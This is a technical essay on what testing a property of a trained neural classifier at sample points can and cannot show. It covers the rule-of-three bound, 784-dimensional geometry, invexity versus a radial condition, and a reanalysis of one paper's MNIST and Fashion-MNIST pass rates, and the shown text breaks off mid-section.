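# Testing a mathematical property of a trained classifier on data and random points: what the pass rate shows and what it cannot

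## What checking a property at sample points means

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a score for each class; the class with the highest score is its answer. Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on examples they kept out of training. Some uses need a stronger claim about how the score behaves at every possible input. A lender may want a credit score that never falls when the applicant's income rises, a property called monotonicity. Someone who wants each class to fill a single connected region may want an invex score, which has no local minimum above its lowest value. Proving that a trained neural network has such a property is hard, so researchers often run a simple test at the training points, the test points and a large number of random points, and report the percentage that pass. Sapkota and Bhattarai (2021), in *Input Invex Neural Network*, did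 this with a million random points after conceding that they "can not be certain" of invexity in so many dimensions. The value of such a percentage as evidence depends mostly on where the points came from.

### Scores, gradients and linear pieces

The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are grey and measure 28 by 28 pixels. Any image in this format is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so it is a point in a 784-dimensional cube. A network that scores how much an image looks like a 3 is a function f from that cube to the real numbers. Its input gradient at a point is the list of the 784 partial derivatives of f there. Component i is the rate at which the score changes when pixel i brightens slightly and the other pixels stay the same. A computer can calculate the input gradient at any single point in about the time it takes to classify a few images.

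Each unit in the network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to the result. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, while LeakyReLU multiplies them by a small fixed number. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that a ReLU unit is linear as long as its sum stays on one side of zero, so the whole network is linear (strictly, linear plus a constant) on any set of inputs for which the same units have positive sums. Such a network is piecewise-linear. It divides the input space into many flat-sided regions, and its input gradient is constant within each one.

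In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) work through a network small enough to analyze by hand. It has two inputs and six hidden ReLU units and computes f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)). Where x is positive and y is larger than x, the first two units in each hidden layer are on and the third is off. Multiplying out the weights then gives f = −x, with gradient (−1, 0). Where x is at most 0 and y is at least 0, f is constant at 0. Everywhere else, f = −y, with gradient (0, −1).

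A global property is a statement about a function that must hold at every input in its domain, such as "f never rises when x rises". A pointwise condition is one that can be checked at a single input. The natural condition for this property is that the first component of the gradient is not positive. The violation set is the set of inputs where the condition fails. For the little network, this component is −1 or 0 on every piece, so the violation set is empty.

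The sampling distribution is the rule the checker uses to draw points, and the pass rate is the percentage of checked points where the condition holds. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) give an example with a large violation set. Their toy network takes two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output should never be negative. At the input (1, 0), the two hidden sums are 5 and −1, ReLU turns them into 5 and 0, and the output is −5. To find out how common such failures are, they repeatedly split the input square in two and ran a verifier (a program that decides whether a box contains any violation) on each part. On a grid with steps of 0.01, they counted violations at 8,951 of 10,201 points, or 87.7%.

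Uniform draws from that square would therefore give a pass rate of about 12%. Draws from only the remaining corner would give 100% for the same network and condition. The network and the condition determine the violation set, but the pass rate also depends on the sampling distribution.

### One failure against any number of passes

The single point (1, 0) proves that the toy network's output is sometimes negative, however many other points pass. But passes cannot prove that the output is never negative while any points remain unchecked. Karl Popper built a philosophy of science on this asymmetry. The stock example, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is "all swans are white", which no number of white swans can conclusively verify.

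Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers, which has 2^54 possible inputs. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he calculated that testing them all at 2^14 multiplications a second would take about 30,000 years. Anything less is "testing by sampling", which can miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that anyone who wants assurance has to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

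If 99% of the checked points pass, the 1% that fail disprove the claim that the condition holds everywhere. The pass rate then only estimates how large the violation set is under the sampling distribution. A single failure also disproves the global property if the condition is necessary for it. If the condition is merely sufficient, a function can fail it at some points and still have the property.

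Dijkstra's slogan has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay that takes the slogan as its title, mentions two. If the set of inputs is small and finite, one can test them all. Tests can also complete a proof, when one divides the inputs into classes, proves that whatever holds for one member of a class holds for all of them, and tests one member of each. Piecewise-linear networks seem well suited to this second method. For example, the function max(−y, min(0, −x)) has three pieces, and checking the gradient at (1, 2), (−1, 1) and (1, −1) tests one point on each. All three checks pass, and since the function is continuous, this proves that it never rises with x.

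A network can have too many regions to check one by one. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions is intractable in general, even for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard, so in the worst case the running time of every known method grows impractically fast with the size of the network. Finding a single violation of a simple input-output property is also NP-hard. People therefore test the property at sample points. Without a list of the regions or a limit on how fast the function can change between neighbouring points, a pass at one input implies nothing about the input next to it.

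Random draws may never find a violation that exists. Suppose a smooth score has one false minimum, at a single point, and the condition is that the gradient is not zero except at the true minimum. The condition fails only at the false minimum. That point has no volume, so a random draw lands on it with probability zero, and the pass rate stays at 100% however many points are drawn. A usable pointwise condition must therefore fail on a region with some volume whenever the property fails.

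### The zero-failure bound

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a Boolean guarantee, which either affirms that a property holds or gives a counterexample, from a statistical guarantee, which has a quantified error tolerance. If the property holds at every random point tested, that result can support a statistical guarantee.

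Let p be the probability that a point from the sampling distribution falls in the violation set. One draw passes with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Now ask how large p could be before a clean run became a one-in-twenty surprise:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/N. If N independent points all pass, the violation set has probability at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

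For N = 10,000 the bound is 0.0003, and for N = 1,000,000 it is 0.000003. Sampling is attractive mainly because this bound does not depend on the number of input dimensions, the size of the network or the shape of the distribution. A million passes with no failures give the same bound in 784 dimensions as in two. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a related result that holds for any distribution. With a chosen confidence, the smallest and largest values a unit takes on n random inputs enclose its values on a chosen fraction of all inputs.

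The 95% describes the method. If p were above 3/N, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being at most 3/N. Also, 3/N is an upper bound on p, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds, chosen for caution, can backfire when used as estimates in later calculations.

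If some points fail, the binomial distribution gives an upper limit on p. With 100 failures among 10,000 points, p is at most about 1.2% at the same confidence. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) argues that anyone reporting a classifier's results should use this type of bound, computed from the test set.

The number of points a checker needs also depends on the question. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the output of a small ReLU network stays inside a given disc with probability at least 0.999, at 99.9% confidence. One of its methods needs 12,510 samples and only has to find the largest distance from the edge of the disc among them. The other needs 3,800,452 because it estimates the entire distribution of those distances to within 0.001 everywhere. For the same probability and confidence, the zero-failure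 calculation gives about 6,900 points, all of which must pass.

These results depend on assumptions that are easy to violate. One is that the draws are independent. Ten thousand images made by slightly shifting and rotating 100 originals may carry little more information than the originals. The bound for 100 independent draws is 0.03, compared with 0.0003 for 10,000.

The checker also has to choose the model before drawing the points. Training points don't meet this condition, because training sets the weights according to their behaviour at those points. If the training procedure penalises violations, it removes them from the training points first. The chance that N fresh points all miss an existing violation set is (1 − p)^N, so this formula doesn't apply when the optimiser has shaped the violation set around the points.

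*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) contains an extreme case of this, with correct labelling as the pointwise condition. The experiment replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a random one. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly. Applied to the 50,000 training images, the zero-failure formula gives an error rate of at most 0.00006. The true error rate on fresh images with equally random labels is 0.9, or 15,000 times that bound, because any guess among ten classes is right one time in ten.

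Test points are suitable as long as nobody used them to choose the network. Random points that the checker draws after training meet this requirement automatically. For test data, Huchette and colleagues describe the usual practice of comparing candidates on a separate validation set and using the test set only for the winner. A team that checks 100 networks on the same points and reports one with no failures needs to correct for that choice. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 by 100, which raises the bound from 3/N to about 7.6/N.

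Finally, the bound covers only the distribution that the checker sampled. If the classifier will face the same distribution in use, p is its failure rate per use, which is what an engineer wants to know. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, defend statistical certificates on these grounds. They follow aviation in treating faults as random events, and they exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate's scope. They also acknowledge that the method's reliability depends on the quality and distribution of the sampling. Even when the distributions match, a small p can allow many failures if the system is used heavily. At three in a million, a system that handles ten million inputs a day could fail 30 times a day.

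### Random points in 784 dimensions

The easiest way to sample images is to draw each pixel independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. This distribution is peculiar because images with 784 pixels fill a 784-dimensional cube, which has very different geometry from a three-dimensional one.

Testing cannot cover the whole input space of a classifier that takes 784-pixel images. Even with only two values per pixel, there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. A machine that had checked 10^18 of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36. Ordinary image files allow 256 grey levels per pixel, so the set of possible images is finite but has about 10^1888 members. If a million random draws from that set show no violations, we can estimate that the violating share is at most about three in a million, which still allows more than 10^1882 violating images.

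A ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions has volume π^392/392!, or about 10^−653, so it fills at most about that fraction of the cube, which has volume 1. Yet 1 is a natural distance between pictures. Switching one pixel from black to white moves a picture that far, and so does changing every pixel by 0.036, roughly nine of the 256 grey levels, which a viewer might well not notice. If the violation set were one such ball around some digit, a checker would need at least 10^653 uniform draws, on average, to hit it once.

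Random points are far apart. The squared difference between two pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the squared distance between two random 784-pixel images averages 784/6, or about 131. The distance is therefore about 11.4, and it varies little from pair to pair. Even after a million draws, the nearest sample to a new random image is typically more than 10 away.

The same averaging confines the samples to a thin shell. Points of the cube can lie anywhere from 0 to 14 from its centre, but uniform random images lie 8.08 from it on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Their mean brightness is 0.50 plus or minus 0.01, so they all look like the same grey static.

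Handwritten digits lie in a different part of the cube from the random images. Most of their pixels are black background, so the mean brightness over MNIST is about 0.13, some 36 standard deviations below that of the random images. A typical digit lies about 13.5 from the centre of the cube, out towards the corners. Roughly half of MNIST is at least as dark as the average digit, but a uniform draw is that dark with probability below 10^−93. A network could violate its condition on every image that dark and still pass a trillion uniform checks without a failure. The zero-failure bound would still be correct, but it would apply only to uniform random images, which look like grey static.

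Violations need not be confined to small balls, so the 10^−653 should not be taken as the size of a typical violation set. If the condition fails whenever one particular pixel is brighter than 0.99, for example, the violation set is a slab only 0.01 thick. The slab is much thinner than the ball, but it runs the full width of the cube in the other 783 directions and fills 1% of the volume. A thousand uniform draws would all miss it with probability 0.00004. In the toy network of Marzari and colleagues, where violations fill 87.7% of the square, ten draws would all miss them less than once in a billion tries.

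In a piecewise-linear network, a condition that depends only on the gradient, such as monotonicity, holds or fails across each linear region as a whole. A region may be a sliver or may stretch from one side of the cube to the other. If a million uniformly random points all pass, it is very unlikely that the failing regions together fill more than a few millionths of the cube. Failing regions may still exist, however, and the digits may lie inside them.

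## Invexity and the condition that is tested in its place

Sapkota and Bhattarai train a separate network for each class of image. A network's score g is low for members of its class and high for everything else, so the class region is the set of inputs at which g is below a chosen threshold, called a sublevel set. They want this region to be in one piece, and they try to achieve this by making g invex. But they evaluate a different condition at their million random points. They can't test invexity itself at random points because of how it is defined.

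### Hanson's definition

A differentiable function f is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes. In symbols, f(a) − f(b) ≥ (a − b)·∇f(b) for all inputs a and b. Here ∇f(b) is the gradient at b, and the dot means multiplying two lists of numbers component by component and adding up the results. In 1981 Morgan Hanson was studying when the standard optimality conditions for a constrained problem guarantee a true optimum. As Mishra and Giorgi (2008) recount in *Invex Functions (The Smooth Case)*, he noticed that the proofs never relied on the particular form of the term a − b. So he put an arbitrary function η in its place. A differentiable function f of n variables is invex if there is some η, taking two inputs and returning n numbers, such that

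f(a) − f(b) ≥ η(a, b)·∇f(b) for all a and b.

Convex functions are the special case η(a, b) = a − b. B. D. Craven coined the name "invex" as an abbreviation of "invariant convex". A smooth, reversible change of coordinates preserves invexity, though it can destroy convexity.

The definition is hard to picture because it puts no restriction on η. Craven and Glover found a much plainer description, that a function is invex if and only if every stationary point (an input where the gradient is zero) is a global minimum. *What is Invexity?* (Ben-Israel and Mond, 1986) gives a short proof.

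One direction is immediate. If ∇f(b) = 0, the right-hand side of Hanson's inequality is zero whatever η is, so f(a) ≥ f(b) for every a. For the other direction, suppose every stationary point is a global minimum. At stationary points b, set η(a, b) = 0, and the inequality holds because f(b) is the lowest value. Everywhere else, set

η(a, b) = (f(a) − f(b)) ∇f(b) / |∇f(b)|².

Taking the dot product with ∇f(b) cancels the denominator and leaves exactly f(a) − f(b), so the inequality holds with equality.

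The function x²/(x² + 1), for example, is not convex because it flattens out on both sides, but it is invex because its only stationary point is its minimum at x = 0. The function x³ is not invex, because its gradient is zero at x = 0 but it has lower values for negative x. A function with no stationary points, such as f(x) = x, is always invex.

Zălinescu (2012), in *A critical view on invexity*, considers the literature on the subject too large. He counted 350 articles with "invex" or a related term in the title, and he saw the basic notion as only another way of saying that stationary points are global minima. Many of the papers he read had unclear definitions, trivial results or wrong proofs. A recurring fault was to leave unclear whether η is given in advance or only has to exist. The distinction matters because the parabola x²/2 is convex, and therefore invex, yet it violates Hanson's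 inequality for an η that Zălinescu writes down. A violation for one chosen η therefore shows only that this η does not work, and the function may still be invex.

### Why random points cannot test the definition

Suppose a checker draws random pairs a and b and tests whether some η(a, b) satisfies Hanson's inequality. Every pair with ∇f(b) ≠ 0 passes, because the formula above gives a suitable η(a, b). Ben-Israel and Mond point out that, for a given pair, the condition is a single linear inequality in the n unknown components of η, and its solutions fill a half-space. The formula works for any differentiable function at any point with a nonzero gradient, whether or not the function is invex.

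The function sin x is not invex, because its peaks are stationary points but not minima. At b = 0 the gradient is 1, and η(a, 0) = sin a satisfies the inequality for every a. Similar choices work at every other b except the peaks and troughs, which are isolated points that random draws miss. The test therefore has a 100% pass rate for sin x and for practically any other smooth function.

The inequality can fail only at a stationary point b, where it requires f(a) ≥ f(b) for all a, so that b is a global minimum. Even a checker who found a stationary point would therefore have to compare f(b) with the value of f at every other input.

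The test would be somewhat informative if η were fixed in advance. With η(a, b) = a − b, it would test for convexity, which is a stronger property than is needed here. Other choices of η require knowing the function well. Nishioka (2025), in *Revisiting Invex Functions*, says invexity is hard to verify because its definition involves an unknown η, which he calls the kernel function. To address this, he builds explicit kernels for particular families of functions. Proving that a formula for η works for every pair of points, including stationary points, proves invexity. The formula with |∇f(b)|² in the denominator can't provide such a proof because it is undefined when b is a stationary point.

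The digit classifiers use LeakyReLU units, so their scores have kinks where two linear regions meet, and no gradient exists there. The theorem still holds in Nishioka's version, which counts a kink as stationary if some weighted average of the gradients of the neighbouring pieces is zero. For |x|, the gradients on the two sides of 0 are −1 and 1, which average to 0, so 0 is stationary. Unless a whole region is flat, the stationary points of a piecewise-linear network all lie on the boundaries between regions, which have no volume, so random draws miss them too.

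### The radial condition

Sapkota and Bhattarai therefore test something else. They give each network a centre x*, a point in the input space that training adjusts along with the weights, and they ask whether the score rises as one moves directly away from it:

∇g(x)·(x − x*) > 0 for every x other than x*.

This is the radial condition. Its left-hand side, the radial product, takes one gradient and one subtraction to compute. (They also divide by the distance from x to x*, which turns the product into a slope and leaves its sign unchanged.)

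If the radial condition holds everywhere, the class region is in one piece. The proof takes two lines:

1. Along any ray x* + tu, where u is a direction of length 1, the slope of g is ∇g(x* + tu)·u, which is positive for all t > 0, so g rises all the way along the ray.
2. If g(x) ≤ c, then g ≤ c on the whole segment from x* to x, so any two points of the sublevel set are connected by a path through x*.

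A set is star-shaped if it contains the whole segment from some centre to each of its points. One can shrink such a set to its centre along these segments, so it has no holes and is simply connected, which is the property Sapkota and Bhattarai require. The first line also shows that g is invex, because no point except x* can be stationary and x* is the global minimum.

The argument along rays works in any number of dimensions. Sapkota and Bhattarai instead start from a more general rule, in which one adds a new function to an existing invex function f and requires the gradient of the sum to have a positive component along ∇f everywhere. They argue for this rule in one and two dimensions, largely from pictures, and say they have no proof for higher dimensions. They then derive the radial condition by letting f be a cone with its tip at x*. The argument along rays doesn't use the general rule,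 so the missing proof doesn't affect the condition they tested on digits.

For piecewise-linear networks the proof needs a small change, because a ray can run along a kink, where g has no gradient. Almost every ray meets the kinks only at isolated points, and g rises along each of these rays. By continuity, g can't fall along the remaining rays. It might stay level for a stretch, but the sublevel sets are still star-shaped.

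If some sublevel set of g is in two pieces, then g must fall somewhere along some ray from x*. If g also has a continuous gradient, the radial product is negative at a point on that ray and throughout a small ball around it. Violations of the radial condition therefore fill some volume, unlike violations of Hanson's inequality, and random draws have a chance, however small, of finding one.

Some functions that aren't invex still pass the radial test at random points. Let g be a function of one variable with slope x(x − 1)², and put the centre at 0. The radial product is x²(x − 1)², which is positive except at 0 and 1. The point 1 is stationary but isn't a minimum, so g isn't invex, yet random draws will keep passing. The sublevel sets of g are still single intervals, so this kind of failure is harmless to someone who cares about connected regions. The radial condition is arguably closer than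 invexity to what Sapkota and Bhattarai need.

### How training encourages the condition

Their training method, the gradient-clipped gradient penalty, adds two components to ordinary training. Each step processes a small batch of images as follows.

1. The network computes its score for every image in the batch.
2. The program computes the input gradient of the score at each image.
3. It takes the direction from the centre x* to the image, scaled to length 1, and forms the dot product with the gradient. Call the result r, the outward slope of the score at that image.
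4. It calculates a penalty that is large when r is negative and almost zero when r is comfortably positive. It averages this over the batch, multiplies by a constant λ, and works out how the weights should change to reduce it.
5. It works out separately how the classification loss would like each image's score to change. This is the loss gradient at the network's output.
6. It clips that gradient, limiting its size to a value that depends on r. If r is negative, the limit is close to zero.
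7. It passes the clipped gradient back to the weights, combines it with the penalty's gradient, and updates the weights.

The penalty starts from ¼ ln(1 + e^(−20(r − 0.1))), apart from a sign that has no effect, and puts this through a standard loss that is quadratic for small values and linear for large ones. For r = −0.2 the outcome is about 1.0, for r = 0 it is 0.14, and for r = 0.5 it is practically zero. The penalty is still noticeable at r = 0, so it pushes towards a small positive margin. The clipping limit is (1/20) ln(1 + e^(20r)) for r below about 0.15 and 3r − 0.084 above that. (The paper's prose swaps the two formulas, but their names and shapes show which is which.)

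Suppose the classification loss has a gradient of 0.8 at some image. If r = 0.5 there, the limit is 1.42 and the gradient is unchanged. If r = −0.2, the limit is 0.0009 and the gradient is reduced to that value. Sapkota and Bhattarai added the clipping because, in earlier penalty methods, the classification loss could oppose the penalty at the same image and outweigh it. With clipping, the classification loss at an image that violates the condition has almost no effect on training until the violation is gone.

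These steps encourage the condition but do not guarantee it. The network uses the same weights for every image, so an update that suits one image also changes the gradient at others. Clipping stops the loss at a violating image from contributing to the update, but the loss at other images can still move r in the wrong direction at that image. λ sets the relative weight of the two goals. Sapkota and Bhattarai chose λ = 2 by trial and error, as a compromise between stable training and a tighter constraint.

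The penalty also acts only at the points in the batch. To penalise violations away from the data, they added blends of training images for the MNIST networks and random points for a two-dimensional toy problem. They found that blending did little for convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters all over an image) and left it out for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the MNIST format.

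A pass at one point doesn't even show that the condition holds throughout the linear region around it. The gradient v is the same throughout the region, but the radial product v·(x − x*) also depends on the position x. It is positive on one side of the hyperplane through x* perpendicular to v and negative on the other, so a region that this hyperplane cuts through contains both passes and failures. Even with a complete list of regions, testing one arbitrary point in each wouldn't be enough to verify the condition, though it is enough for monotonicity.

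Sapkota and Bhattarai also tested the method on a simpler constraint, using small networks with two inputs. The constraint was to keep the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function can change per unit of distance, at or below 1. On two regression problems, all 12 runs stayed below 1. On a classification problem with two interleaved spirals, four of six runs exceeded it, with values up to 1.20. The clipping evidently helped, since a plain penalty on the same spirals gave values between 1.38 and 2.26. But because the method can miss its target with two inputs and about 20 hidden units, it can't be assumed to meet the target with 784 inputs.

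The paper acknowledges that its method can't guarantee the constraint. It also suggests that when all the data points pass, one can argue that some invex function with the same gradients at those points satisfies the condition everywhere. Such a function may exist, but it would be different from the trained network, which is what classifies the images.

### An invex function that fails the check

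The function f(x, y) = x² + (y − 3x²)² becomes u² + v², a round bowl, in the coordinates u = x and v = y − 3x². This change of coordinates is smooth and reversible, so f is invex by Craven's result. Nishioka uses the same argument for Rosenbrock's banana function, which has a valley that curves in the same way and is a standard test problem for optimisers.

One can also check this directly from the gradient, whose components are 2x − 12x(y − 3x²) and 2(y − 3x²). The second is zero only if y = 3x², and the first then reduces to 2x, so the only stationary point is the origin, where f has its lowest value, 0. The origin is also the only possible centre for the radial condition, because a function that rises along every ray from x* has its minimum at x*.

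At the point (1, 4.5), y − 3x² is 1.5, so the gradient is (−16, 3) and the radial product about the origin is

−16 × 1 + 3 × 4.5 = −2.5.

The check fails. On the straight line from (1, 4.5) to the origin, f first rises from 3.25 to about 3.47 and then falls to 0. But on the curved path (t, 1.5t + 3t²), f equals 3.25t², which falls steadily as t goes from 1 to 0.

Nishioka's method gives an explicit kernel for this function. For a target (a, b) and a starting point (x, y), the kernel is η = (a − x, b − y − 3(a − x)²), which is the straight displacement plus a quadratic correction. From (1, 4.5) to the origin, η is (−1, −7.5), the initial direction of the curved path. Its dot product with the gradient is −6.5. The change in f is larger, at −3.25, so Hanson's inequality holds.

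The radial product is negative, which violates the condition, on two curved bands that together fill 6.9% of the rectangle with x between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 6. Points drawn uniformly from the rectangle would therefore give a pass rate of about 93%, even though the function is invex and its sublevel sets are all connected. A failure disproves the radial condition, but not invexity or connectedness. Sapkota and Bhattarai note that a function violating their general rule may still be invex.

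The radial condition therefore rules out useful functions along with bad ones. A spiral arm, for example, is connected, but no centre makes it star-shaped. On the two-spiral problem, a network trained with the radial condition reached 96.25% accuracy, while an ordinary network reached 100%. Sapkota and Bhattarai also reached 100% by taking the trained network as a new starting function and applying their more general rule once. They couldn't prove that rule in higher dimensions, but this problem has only two dimensions.

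### An invex function with two separate valleys

Could one drop the radial condition and aim for invexity directly? Sapkota and Bhattarai state as a general fact that the sublevel sets of an invex function are simply connected. This is false, and a polynomial in two variables shows it:

f(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + (x²y − x − 1)².

The mathematician John D. Cook discusses the negative of this function, which has two peaks and no other critical points. Both squares are zero only if x is 1 or −1 and x²y = x + 1, so f reaches its minimum of 0 only at (−1, 0) and (1, 2).

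The derivative in y is 2x²(x²y − x − 1), so a stationary point must have x = 0 or x²y = x + 1. On the line x = 0, the derivative in x is 2, so no point there is stationary. If x²y = x + 1, the derivative in x reduces to 4x(x² − 1). Since x cannot be 0 in this case, it must be 1 or −1, which gives the two minima again. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum, so f is invex.

On the line x = 0, which separates the two minima, f equals (−1)² + (−1)² = 2 for every y. A sublevel set with a threshold between 0 and 2 contains both minima but no point of the line, so it is in at least two pieces. If f were the score of a classifier with a threshold of 1, the class would have two separate regions, even though the score is invex.

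In one dimension this can't happen, because a function that goes up and comes down again has a peak in between. In two dimensions it can, because there may be no lowest point at which to cross from one minimum to the other. Here, the straight path between the minima is highest at about (0.23, 1.23), where f is about 2.25. A path that crosses at y = 10 only has to climb to about 2.05, and one that crosses at y = 100 to about 2.005. The height keeps falling towards 2 as y increases but never reaches it, so there is no lowest crossing point, which is where the missing stationary point would have been.

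This function would fail a radial check. The centre would have to be one of the two minima, and along the ray from either one towards the other, the function rises to 2.25 and then falls to 0. The radial product is negative where the function falls.

Mishra and Giorgi give a similar but simpler example. The function y(x² − 1)², defined on the half-plane where y is positive, has its minima on two separate lines, x = 1 and x = −1. They used it to correct an earlier claim that the minima of an invex function form a convex set, and published it well before anyone trained an invex network. Thoma, Shen and He (2026), in *On the Connectedness of Sublevel Sets in Invex Optimization*, give a similar example on the whole plane and list Sapkota and Bhattarai among those who had discussed when invexity implies connected sublevel sets.

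Their own answer adds a growth condition. Call f increasing at infinity if, for each input x, f exceeds f(x) everywhere outside some bounded region. If f is invex, has a continuous gradient and is increasing at infinity, then every sublevel set is connected. The proof uses a mountain pass theorem. If a sublevel set were in two pieces, a barrier on which f is strictly above the threshold could separate them. The growth condition rules out a mountain pass at infinity, so f would have a stationary point above the threshold, which is impossible for an invex function. The two-valley polynomial fails the growth condition because it equals 2 along an entire line.

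Part of the confusion may come from the term "invex set". Sapkota and Bhattarai treat it as equivalent to "simply connected set", citing earlier work. In the definition that Zălinescu quotes, a set K is invex if there is some η such that y + λη(x, y) stays in K for all x and y in K and all λ between 0 and 1. As he notes, η = 0 satisfies this for any set, including two separate discs. Sapkota and Bhattarai mention his criticism but set it aside, saying they are concerned only with invex functions and simply connected sets. Their general statement goes wrong in the step from invex functions to simply connected sets.

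### The image cube and the choice between classes

All these results concern functions on the whole space or an open subset of it, whereas images lie in a closed cube. In Nishioka's example, the function x − y² has no stationary points, so it is invex, and its sublevel sets on the whole plane are connected. Restricted to the box with x between −1 and 0 and y between −2 and 1, it has a local minimum of −2 at the corner (−1, 1), while its global minimum is −5, at (−1, −2). With a threshold of −1.5, the sublevel set inside the box is in two pieces, one at each end of the y range.

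The radial condition avoids this problem if the centre lies inside the cube, since the segment from the centre to any image then stays inside. If the centre lies outside, the segment can leave through a wall, and a star-shaped region may meet the cube in two separate parts. Sapkota and Bhattarai's published pseudocode does not constrain the centre to the cube. Anyone who reports a pass rate for connectedness should therefore report whether the centre ended up inside the cube, which is easy to check.

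A class's final region can be disconnected even when every class has a perfect radial score, because the classifier picks the class with the lowest score at each point. Suppose there is one input x and two classes, with scores |x| and 1 + |x|/2, which both rise steadily away from 0. The second score is lower when |x| is above 2, so the classifier picks the second class on two separate half-lines. Sapkota and Bhattarai concede that choosing among their ten networks in this way doesn't produce connected regions.

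## The pass rates of the digit and clothing classifiers

Sapkota and Bhattarai trained 30 image networks with this penalty and tested the radial condition on each one. Ten are fully connected networks that classify the MNIST digits. They have 784 inputs, hidden layers of 200 and 100 units, and one output, and every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer. The other twenty are convolutional networks, ten for the same digits and ten for the ten kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. When the predicted class is the one with the highest of the ten class probabilities, the penalty lowers accuracy by at most about 0.6 percentage points compared with ordinary networks.

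For each network, the paper gives two pass rates for the radial condition, to four decimal places. The first covers all 70,000 images in the collection, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The second covers those images pooled with a million random points. The tables label both rates "Invexity %", an odd unit because a function is either invex or not.

Sapkota and Bhattarai concede that they "can not be certain" of invexity, but they present the check as a way "to verify that our function is invex".

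### Separating the images from the random points

The images make up only 6.5% of the 1,070,000 points, so the pooled pass rate mostly reflects the random points. The paper doesn't report a separate rate for the random points, but one can calculate it by converting the pooled and image pass rates to counts and subtracting.

For the convolutional digit-8 network, all 70,000 images passed, and the pooled rate for images and random points is 6.5421%. The images alone would produce that rate (70,000 passes out of 1,070,000), and rounding could hide only one more pass, so at most one of the million random points passed.

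The convolutional digit-4 network's pooled pass rate of 10.0613% implies about 107,656 passes. Of these, 69,990 were on images and the remaining 37,666 were on random points, which is 3.8% of the million random points tested. The fully connected digit-7 network passed on every image, and its pooled rate of 33.2285% implies that it also passed on 28.6% of the random points.

The table gives the results of the same arithmetic for all 30 networks. An entry of 100 means that not one random point failed.

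| Class | Digits, fully connected: images failed | Random points passed (%) | Digits, convolutional: images failed | Random points passed (%) | Clothing, convolutional: images failed | Random points passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.97 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 96.3 | 0 | 99.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 88.8 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 98.3 |
| 3 | 11 | 72.0 | 0 | 99.995 | 2 | 99.91 |
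| 4 | 2 | 100 | 10 | 3.8 | 5 | 99.84 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 1 | 97.1 | 0 | 99.9995 | 1 | 99.81 |
| 7 | 0 | 28.6 | 0 | 99.95 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| 9 | 9 | 99.9993 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The training worked very well on the images, where only 47 of the 2.1 million checks failed. The results on the random points were different, and testing on either set of points cannot replace testing on the other. Ten networks passed on every image but failed on some random points.

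Five networks did the reverse. The fully connected digit-1 network has an image pass rate of 99.9971%, which means two failures. Its pooled rate of 99.9998% also means two failures, so all one million random points passed. Testing only random points would have missed the two MNIST images that violate the condition.

Seven more networks failed on both kinds of points. In total, the check disproved the radial condition for 22 of the 30 networks, and the other eight had no failures.

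In their main text, Sapkota and Bhattarai write that the Fashion-MNIST classifiers follow the rule on more than 99% of the data points and more than 99% of the random points. This is true of the average over all ten classes and of every class except class 2 (pullovers), whose pooled rate is 98.4567% and whose rate on the random points alone is slightly lower. For MNIST, they say only that some classifiers have lower percentages, which understates how low rates of 3.8% and zero are.

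Accuracy does not predict these failures. Among the convolutional digit networks, the one for digit 4 is the most accurate at telling its own class from the others (99.7%), yet it fails on 96% of the random points. The network for digit 9 is the least accurate (97.9%) and passes on every point.

For the digit-8 network, the score falls with distance from the centre at practically every random point. The class region stops being star-shaped only if, somewhere along a ray, the score rises above the threshold and later drops below it again. The slope at a single point doesn't show whether this happens. A checker could find out by evaluating the score at many points along the ray through each failure, which would take little more computation than the original test.

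### Why random points pass or fail together

Most of the digit classifiers' pass rates on random points are close to 100%, and two are close to zero. If the random points are images with independent, uniformly drawn pixels, the convolutional networks' pass rates have a simple explanation.

Each of these networks applies two layers of filters, which turn the image into a 6 by 6 grid of positions with 32 numbers at each. It then averages each of the 32 numbers over the 36 positions, and the score is a weighted sum of these averages. The numbers at each position depend only on a 13 by 13 pixel patch of the image. Since the slope of an average is the average of the slopes, the radial product is also an average of 36 local terms.

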